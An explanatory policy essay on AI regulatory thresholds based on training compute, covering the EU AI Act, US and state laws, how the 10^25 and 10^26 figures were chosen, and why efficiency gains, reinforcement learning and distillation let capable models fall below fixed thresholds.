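# Retrospective and prospective thresholds in AI regulation: why triggers set from past models fall behind

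## Regulatory thresholds for AI and the laws that use them

A regulatory threshold is a line set in law, and a company or product that crosses it comes under legal duties. For example, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create for society. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have set thresholds for the most capable AI models, out of concern that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could itself carry out a cyberattack with no human in charge. Nearly all of these thresholds are based on the amount of computation a developer uses to train the model.

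### Triggers and duties

A law that regulates AI through a threshold needs a trigger, which determines whom it covers, and a duty, which is what those people must do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) divide the drafting into five questions: which risks the legislature wants to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable quantity identifies those models, at what value of that quantity concern begins, and what the developer must then do. The third and fourth answers make up the trigger, and the fifth is the duty.

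A law on advanced AI needs a trigger because almost everyone who trains a model, including students, hobbyists, hospitals and banks, does not pose the dangers the law is meant to address. It would be unreasonable to make most of them write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities and pay an outside auditor, and no regulator has the staff to read the resulting paperwork.

Nobody can directly measure the risks lawmakers worry about by inspecting a new model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without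 meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. This definition reasonably describes what to fear, but it is useless for deciding who has to file a report next month, because the developer and the regulator could argue endlessly about whether a model meets it. The law's trigger therefore uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.

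The harm a bad proxy does depends on the duty it triggers. Catching a harmless model by mistake takes up an afternoon of its developer's time if the duty is to notify an agency, but does far more harm if the result is a ban or a year of audits. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using crude measures to trigger light duties and better measures to trigger heavy ones. They propose training compute as an "initial filter" that regulators use to choose which models to examine more closely. The results of that examination, such as tests of what the model can do, then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, takes the same position and adds that a threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

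### Training compute and how to estimate it

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer processes a great deal of data and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. For a language model, the data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points.

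The thresholds in this section all measure a total number of operations. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, a chip's operations per second are the car's speed. The two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, wrongly gives the unit in these laws as operations "per second".

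For the kind of model these laws have in mind, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) trained on 15 trillion tokens of text (1.5 × 10^13), the estimate is 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the European threshold of 10^25 and a little more than a third of the American threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need roughly 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

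The other way to count operations is from the hardware. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 10,000 of these chips a year. It would take longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25. These estimates exclude staff and failed experiments, and assume a rental price for newer chips that the paper calls "rather optimistic".

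Whether a model crosses a compute threshold can depend on whether the total includes work done after the main training run, when developers improve the model through fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers). Heim and Koessler would exclude that work. In the large models they knew of in 2024, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%, and other companies often do it later, on copies of the model. A recital in the EU's AI Act, however, counts fine-tuning and the making of synthetic training data, and the American state laws count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer.

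### Why lawmakers chose compute

Industry supported compute thresholds before any government adopted one. Pistillo and colleagues recount that in May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold on capability "or resources like compute" as a starting point for governing very powerful systems, and that Microsoft suggested the same month that a compute threshold might be the best option then available for deciding which models to regulate.

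The main argument for compute thresholds is that training compute roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. More compute lowers loss, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on tasks people care about. A more capable model is more useful to someone with bad intentions. People also rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. Heim and Koessler note that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is perfect. They conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

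The remaining reasons for using compute are practical, and they probably influenced the choice more. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. It is also hard to manipulate, because cutting compute without changing the training methods produces a worse model. With a limit on test scores, a company may be able to lower its score without weakening the model. Cloud providers can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. And because compute costs money, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a special exemption.

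Compute also has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts, because they plan expensive runs in detail, while a test of abilities needs at least a partly trained model. The California Legislature used this advantage in SB 53, which covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the compute threshold, including one who only intends to use that much computation. A developer can therefore come under the law before the model exists.

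These are good reasons for using compute as the measure, but they give much less help in choosing the number. Nothing in them favours 10^26 over 10^25, or over 3 × 10^26, and Heim and Koessler say that there is "high uncertainty" about the risk from models at different amounts of compute. They also conceded from the start that better training methods would lower the compute a given ability requires. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank commentary from August 2026, finds "no strong technical basis" for the legal definitions. That seems fair as a criticism of the particular values, but less fair as a criticism of the choice of compute.

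### The triggers as they stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, set the first compute threshold that a government put into force. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government, report on how they protected the models' weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to the Center for Data Innovation, no model on the market had crossed the threshold when the order was issued. The first to do so was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order on January 20.

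The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the executive order was revoked. State Senator Scott Wiener had put it into a California bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but Wiener used the same figure in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed California. CSIS reports that the American order also served as a benchmark for the negotiators of the European Union's AI Act, who were working on their chapter on advanced models at around the same time. They settled on 10^25, a threshold ten times lower.

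| Law | Training compute | Second condition | Main duty | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Notify the government; report on security of the weights and on red-team results | From October 30, 2023; revoked January 20, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | August 2, 2025 |
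| SB 53, California Legislature | Over 10^26 operations | Heavier duties if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework and risk assessment summaries | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, New York State Senate | Over 10^26 operations | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 |
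| SB 315, Illinois General Assembly | Over 10^26 operations | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Great American AI Act draft; frontier part now the FRONTIER Act bill, U.S. House of Representatives | Over 10^26 operations | In the bill, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit | Not law; framework and first audit due one year after enactment |

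The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless its provider can show that its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The EU can also designate a model below that threshold directly. CSIS describes a lower tier, at 10^23 FLOP, where providers need only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

The American laws apply further tests after the compute threshold. Suppose a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $200 million last year. Under SB 53, it must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, covering details such as intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn of it. If its revenue had been $600 million, it would also have to publish and follow a "frontier AI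 framework", a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. The text of the law applies the lighter duties to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although CSIS treats the law as covering only developers with revenue above $500 million.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a test based on the cost of compute, and it covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The amendment she signed the following March removed both provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. The definitions in the New York State Senate's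 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now follow those in California's SB 53 almost line for line. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is still shorter than California's, and large developers must also disclose their owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the same definitions and adds the audit. When the act takes effect at the start of 2027, a large developer will need a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The law's main requirements, the framework and the audit, do not begin until 2028.

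Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), its main requirements for frontier developers are disclosure, a form of third-party audit and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. The Center for Data Innovation notes that its definition of a frontier model matches California's. In July the sponsors turned the frontier part into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but changes the second test so that spending on AI counts alongside revenue. The company in the example above, with $200 million in revenue, would be a large developer under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI over the past three years.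 Developers in a further tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would face assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached a floor vote.

A few proposals replace the amount of compute with another measure or combine it with other criteria. According to CSIS, Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 uses spending on compute, with thresholds of over $5 million for the model and over $100 million across the developer's models in the past 12 months. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars lists compute as one criterion among several. All the compute thresholds that have become law in the United States use 10^26 operations.

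Both figures in the table, 10^25 and 10^26, date from 2023, when lawmakers were working from the models of that year. Developers now train and release different models, and the relation between the compute that goes into a model and what it can do has also changed.

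## What makes a threshold retrospective or prospective

Whether a threshold is retrospective or prospective depends on whether one is asking about the evidence behind it, its position among the models of the day, or the point in a model's life when the duty begins. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are not retrospective merely because lawmakers chose them in 2023. Debates about AI law often mix up these questions, so one person can correctly praise a threshold for acting early while another correctly criticizes the same threshold as out of date.

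### Evidence, position and timing

The evidence is what lawmakers looked at when they picked the measure and the number. It may be a list of existing models and their training compute, or a forecast of what developers would build over the next few years. A forecast also starts from past data, but it adds a claim about how things will change.

A threshold's position is where it stood, when it was adopted, relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence. For mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put models below the frontier at 10^24 to 10^25 operations, models at the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26, and models above it, which no developer had yet reported, at 10^26 to 10^27. They consider models above the frontier the most important to include, because their dangerous capabilities are the hardest to predict. A lower threshold adds a margin of safety but also creates paperwork for models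 that turn out to be harmless.

Timing concerns when the duty begins: before training, before release, or only after someone has suffered harm. Ordinary liability law is the clearest example of late timing. A court hearing a claim against a developer examines the harm and the developer's conduct, and it doesn't need to know how many operations were used in training. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen trouble, but a number in a statute would not decide the case. Liability therefore applies late but remains usable as models change, while compute thresholds tend to apply earlier and become outdated.

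A threshold is retrospective if lawmakers chose its measure or number by observing systems that already existed. It is prospective if they designed it to catch systems that did not exist yet, using a forecast, a reference point that moves with the technology, or a power to revise the number later. A threshold can partly fit both definitions, as the American one does.

### How lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26

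Both numbers make sense only in relation to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose the model's training compute, but *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3.9 × 10^24 for Claude 2, which Anthropic released that July. 10^25 and 10^26 are the nearest powers of ten below and above the GPT-4 estimate.

The EU chose the lower threshold, 10^25. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers from the week negotiators finished the AI Act, justifies this number by saying it "captures the currently most advanced" models, namely GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The Commission added that nobody yet understood well enough what such models could do. According to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above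 10^25 by June 2025, of which GPT-4 was the earliest.

This is a fairly pure example of a retrospective threshold, because officials looked at the biggest models they knew of and set the line just below them. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, the Commission said at a press conference that week that it had not written the rules "with certain companies in mind". That may be true of the duties, but the published case for the number names two companies' products. The evidence was also weaker than it sounds, since it concerned the models' size, which was itself partly guesswork, and not any harm they had done. The Commission was regulating because it knew too little, which is a reasonable ground for asking developers to run tests but gives little help in choosing a number.

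Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed the same method in October 2023. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, with the initial threshold set at the compute of then-current models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2.

The idea behind the American number was published some months before the White House adopted it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, refers in a footnote to an amount of compute "perhaps more than any model that has been trained to date", and estimates that 10^26 would qualify. Pistillo and colleagues group the executive order with proposals of this type, some as high as 10^27. The order does not explain how the number was derived, and both *Data-Centric AI Governance* and Understanding AI's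 *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* call it arbitrary.

It did have a purpose, though. A senior administration official called the threshold "primarily forward-looking" and said it was meant for the next generation of models, as CIO Dive reported. How far forward can be worked out roughly. Heim and Koessler give the growth of training compute as about four times a year, and 10^26 is about 4.5 times the estimate for GPT-4:

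lead time in years = log(threshold ÷ largest model) ÷ log(yearly growth) = log 4.5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.1

That trend implied that a developer would cross the American threshold in the spring of 2024, but none is publicly known to have done so before Grok 3, which was released nearly two years after GPT-4. The threshold was therefore forward-looking in the sense that it was set above existing models.

A lawmaker who picks 10^26 reasons roughly as follows. Models the size of GPT-4 do not seem to have dangerous abilities, and more compute brings more ability, so a model with several times as much compute might be dangerous, and a model with less probably is not. Heim and Koessler state the first premise explicitly. They write that a regulator should choose 10^26 because it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after developers have improved it following the main training run.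 The conclusion that smaller models are probably safe holds for future models only if the relation between compute and ability stays as it was in 2023.

Heim and Koessler note that scaling laws describe past models and do not guarantee how later ones will behave, though they expected any change to be gradual. They also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute. GPT-4 already had some of these improvements when OpenAI released it, but the 10^26 threshold was only 4.5 times its training compute, which left little room for new ones. To allow for this, they suggested that regulators could add a safety buffer of around tenfold, which would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

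Whether a threshold is retrospective or prospective also depends on when a government adopts it. When President Biden signed his order, 10^26 operations was above every model on the market. By April 2025, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), developers had released two models trained with more than that. California adopted the same number when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and New York and Illinois adopted it later still. By then it no longer had the lead over existing models that had made it prospective.

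### Early duties on old evidence

SB 53 nonetheless applies from the start of training, because it counts the compute that a developer intends to use. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run planned at 3 × 10^26 operations.

The revenue test in the same law is based only on the previous year's revenue, while the other half of the definition depends on the developer's plans. A start-up with no sales that raised several billion dollars from investors and began the same run would therefore have only the lighter duties, however capable its model turned out to be.

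In the EU, the duty to notify can also begin before a model meets the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold, or once "it becomes known that this threshold will be met". If a provider plans to use 5 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate over 100 days, the model passes the 10^25 threshold on day 20, but the two weeks start when the provider settles the plan, because it already knows then that the model will pass the threshold.

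It makes sense to act this early because, as Anderljung and colleagues note, thieves can steal a model before its release, and releasing one may be irreversible. When Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. A duty to secure the weights is of little use if it begins after they have leaked.

However, the earlier a duty begins, the more it depends on evidence from older models, a drawback that advocates of compute thresholds usually leave out. Before training starts, a developer knows its budget, its chips, the planned number of parameters and the amount of data. None of these measures what the model can do, so a lawmaker who uses them to judge danger has to rely on how earlier models turned out.

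GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, shows how that can go wrong. Pistillo and colleagues report that early models in its development scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Someone who had seen only the smaller models would have had little reason to expect the jump. Some researchers argue that such jumps come mainly from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. But all-or-nothing scoring still matters to a regulator who cares whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

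A US executive order of June 2026 makes the opposite tradeoff. According to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, it directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities and to use the results to decide which models count as "covered". The evidence then comes from the model itself rather than its predecessors. But the process, which is voluntary for developers, cannot begin on the first day of training because there is no model to test yet.

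California's legislators seem to have wanted definitions that reflect current evidence and can also be applied early. They told the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year in light of "recent evidence", and also to aim at "allowing earlier determinations if possible". But the most informative recent evidence about a model comes from testing that model, and the results arrive too late for an early determination.

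### A legislature in January 2023

A thought experiment helps show how much depends on a threshold's position and how much on the evidence behind it. In it, a legislature decides in January 2023 to regulate powerful AI models and knows only models of the GPT-3 class. This is a slight simplification, because a few larger models existed by then. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

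The legislature considers three thresholds. It could set the line at GPT-3's level, 3 × 10^23, so that the law just covers GPT-3. It could go slightly higher, to 5 × 10^23, and exempt every model it knows about. Or it could set the line well above existing models, at ten times GPT-3's level, 3 × 10^24.

The table applies each threshold to GPT-3 and five later models. The figures for Claude 2, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are estimates from *Data-Centric AI Governance*. Models A and H are small language models that Commission experts used as reference cases for the EU's 2025 guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives their details.

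| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Line at 3 × 10^23 | Line at 5 × 10^23 | Line at 3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10^23 | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Model A, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Model H, 1 billion parameters | 6.5 × 10^23 | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
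| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The legislature would probably spend most of its time choosing between the two lower lines, because that choice decides whether OpenAI has to do anything now. The choice makes no difference for the later models in the table. GPT-4 is above both lines, and so is Model H, although it has 1/175 as many parameters as GPT-3 and nobody had such a small model in mind. Model A is below all three lines, and we can't tell from its compute total whether it is weaker or stronger than GPT-3.

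The highest line does best because it catches the three large models and leaves out the small ones. But this is luck, since the legislature could not have worked out from GPT-3 that ten was the right multiple. If it had chosen a hundred, the line would have been 3 × 10^25, and the law would have missed both Claude 2 and GPT-4. GPT-4 came out two months later with about 70 times GPT-3's compute, although ten times the largest known model must have seemed to leave plenty of room for the future. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 before the debate began, given how long such a model takes to train and prepare.

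Now give the legislature one more fact, the speed at which training compute was growing. It can then estimate the frontier at a later date:

expected frontier = compute of a known model × (yearly growth)^(years elapsed)

From May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, to March 2023 is about 2.8 years. At fourfold annual growth, a rate researchers had already estimated in 2022, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three quarters of the estimate for GPT-4. The legislature would have based this figure on the same model that led it to 3 × 10^23.

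Forecasts are not always so accurate. Egan and Heim wrote that training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, but with doubling every twelve months the formula gives only 2.2 × 10^24, a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. The forecast also covers only size, so the legislature would need a second forecast of what a model of that size could do. Anderljung and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems had improved on standard tests significantly faster than forecasters expected.

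### The objection that all evidence is past evidence

A sceptic could reply that the distinction is empty because every threshold is based on past data, so calling one retrospective is no criticism. The legislature with the growth formula used past data just as much as the one that stopped at GPT-3, and a moving reference point still changes only after someone has built a new model.

Two thresholds can rest on the same evidence and still differ in how easy they are to correct. LawAI, a legal research group that commented on California's plans for frontier AI policy, accepts that "any threshold will inevitably become obsolete" and concludes that lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update. The EU gave the European Commission the power to update its threshold so that, in the Commission's words, the number "continues to single out the most advanced models". In California, the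 Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the Legislature has to pass it.

The European threshold is prospective in law because the Commission can update it, but so far it has worked like a retrospective one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In October, the threshold was still 10^25, according to Rijo.

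Thresholds also differ in what lawmakers have to assume will stay the same. Engineers who build a sea wall to the highest tide on record assume that the sea level will not change, while those who add an allowance for how fast the sea has been rising assume only that the rate will hold. Both rely on the same records of past tides, but the wall built without the allowance may be under water after fifty years.

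A threshold set at a fixed amount of training compute depends on the strong assumption that a dangerous ability will always take about as much compute as it does now. It also depends on society's defences staying about as good as they are. A threshold set by a forecast depends on a steady rate of growth. One set by comparison with the most advanced models depends on the danger staying concentrated among the leaders, and one based on tests depends on the tests continuing to reveal what a model can do. Any of these assumptions may fail, but there is no reason to expect them all to fail at the same speed. The assumption behind a fixed amount of compute is especially likely to fail, because training is expensive and developers profit from finding ways to get the same ability with less compute.

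## Why models of equal capability fall below a fixed threshold

When a developer learns to train the same model with half the compute, the model moves closer to the legal threshold or falls below it, even though its capabilities are the same. Policy researchers call it under-inclusion when a threshold misses models that lawmakers meant it to cover.

### The argument and its premises

The under-inclusion argument has three premises: lawmakers want to cover models that have reached some level of capability, the compute needed to reach that level falls over time, and the threshold stays the same. If all three hold, it will eventually take less compute than the threshold to train models that capable, and the law will not cover those models even if no developer hides anything or designs around the rule.

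The numbers have stayed the same, but it is hard to tell what level of capability they were meant to cover, because no statute names one. The best clue is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, which provides for a yearly review of definitions to make sure that the term "frontier model" still "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". On that reading, 10^26 operations is a proxy for being among the most advanced models of the day. But the same law defines catastrophic risk by harms of a fixed size, such as more than 50 deaths, and a model that can help cause those deaths doesn't become safer when better models come out.

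Whether the law has missed a model depends on which of these two readings is used. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 that is about as good as GPT-4 but took a twentieth of the compute to train. If the law is meant to cover the frontier, it can leave this model out, because GPT-4 left the frontier long ago. If the law is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, and GPT-4 had reached that level, then the law now misses a model as capable as one it would have covered three years earlier.

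### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the term for how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves when researchers find better network designs, better training settings or cleaner data. If the improvement is steady, a simple formula describes it:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

C0 is the compute needed to reach the capability at the start, t is the number of years since then, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. If the required compute halves every m months, g equals 2^(12/m).

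The usual estimate of g comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less compute later models needed for the same quality of prediction. The required compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Eight months gives g = 2^1.5, or about 2.83. For a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the formula then gives, three years later:

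10^25 / 2.83^3 = 10^25 / 22.6 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than a twentieth of the European threshold.

GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 2.2 times the European threshold of 10^25, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. By the same formula, with g = 2.83, the compute needed for a model of that quality falls below the threshold after log 2.2 ÷ log 2.83, or about 0.76 years. That is December 2023, the month in which negotiators finished the AI Act. By August 2025, when the duties began to apply, a new model as good as GPT-4 would have needed about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

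Estimates for the years since 2023 are rougher. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year. That figure includes cheaper chips as well as better methods, so it is larger than g. If a dollar buys about a third more computation each year, better methods account for a factor of 4 ÷ 1.33, or about 3.

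Estimates for 2026 are mostly guesses. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that the new training methods Anthropic gained that year multiply its effective compute by about three. He is an outsider, and his guess covers only one company. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and METR found no matching acceleration in what the models can do, so its estimate doesn't give a value of g.

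The table reruns the example with each of these rates.

| Basis | g, per year | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 | Years until the need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end (halving every 14 months) | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate (8 months) | 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| The figure in Ord without cheaper chips; also Nesov's guess for 2026 | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 |
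| The figure in Ord, if better methods explained all of it | 4 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end (5 months) | 5.3 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 1.4 |

The results for 2026 differ by a factor of about 25, but even at the slowest rate, a model of equal capability falls well below the threshold. The last column is probably more useful for drafting a law, because it shows how long a tenfold safety margin lasts. Heim and Koessler suggested a margin of about that size. If a legislature had adopted it in 2023, better methods would have used it up between late 2024 and 2027.

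At the central estimate, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2026 is about as capable as one that would have taken 2.3 × 10^27 operations with the methods of 2023, around 100 times the compute of GPT-4. With today's methods, the 10^26 threshold in the state laws exempts models far more capable than any that President Biden's order exempted.

### Whether small models gain as much

All of this assumes that one value of g applies to models of every size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption and found it fails. They started from an estimate, based on work by Ho and colleagues, that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed the period's main innovations from small models, one at a time, to see how much worse each model became. These innovations explained a gain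 of less than tenfold. Others, whose effects they took from the literature, contributed a further gain of less than tenfold.

Most of the missing gain depends on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats the design it replaced by a margin that grows with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that margin to large training runs, they could account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. They conclude that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed.

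If efficiency gains depend on scale, no single efficiency figure fits every model, but this weakens the case against the legal thresholds less than it first appears to. Suppose the gain since 2023 has been twentyfold for runs of 10^25 FLOP and only threefold for runs of 10^22. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would now take 5 × 10^23, and the European threshold would miss it. A capability that took 10^22 would now take about 3 × 10^21, but no legislature was worried about that one. Models near the thresholds are large, so they get most of any gain that depends on scale. The finding is mainly a reason to worry less that hobbyists will soon train dangerous models at home.

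The finding casts more doubt on the eight-month halving time. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and the field can only switch to it once. If that switch explains most of the progress from 2012 to 2023, the average over those years may be a poor guide to progress since then. The table's slower rates would then be more accurate for pretraining, unless another advance has brought similar gains.

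### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning may be that something else. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this second stage of training teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that it does not affect pretraining loss. An estimate of efficiency based on pretraining loss therefore leaves out reinforcement learning.

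Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how much a model can improve after pretraining. According to Radar Digital's summary, the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 compared with 149. The two companies measure loss on different data, and the testers did not run every model with the same settings, so a gap of a few points may mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is probably too large to explain this way.

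The American state laws count reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 total, but models can still reach the same capability with a smaller total because an operation of reinforcement learning can add more capability than an operation of pretraining. Suppose a developer has used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model. It could continue pretraining until the total reached 10^26 and the law applied. If another 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would make the model better at programming than all that extra pretraining, the developer will choose reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the law, and the total will stop at 7 × 10^25.

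This cause of drift could weaken if developers come to spend as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Total training compute would then rise again, and the thresholds would cover some of the models they now miss.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. These outputs are cleaner and more useful examples than those on the internet, so the small model becomes more capable than one would expect from its own training compute. Developers do this mainly because small models are cheaper to run.

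A model's compute total can leave out much of the computation that contributed to its capability. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10^12 parameters on 5 × 10^13 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over every threshold in force. The large model then generates 10^12 tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a small model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens, including the new text, which takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even under the EU's approach, which counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, the small model's total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European and the American thresholds. That total excludes the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the large model, although that training is what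 made its text useful for training the small one.

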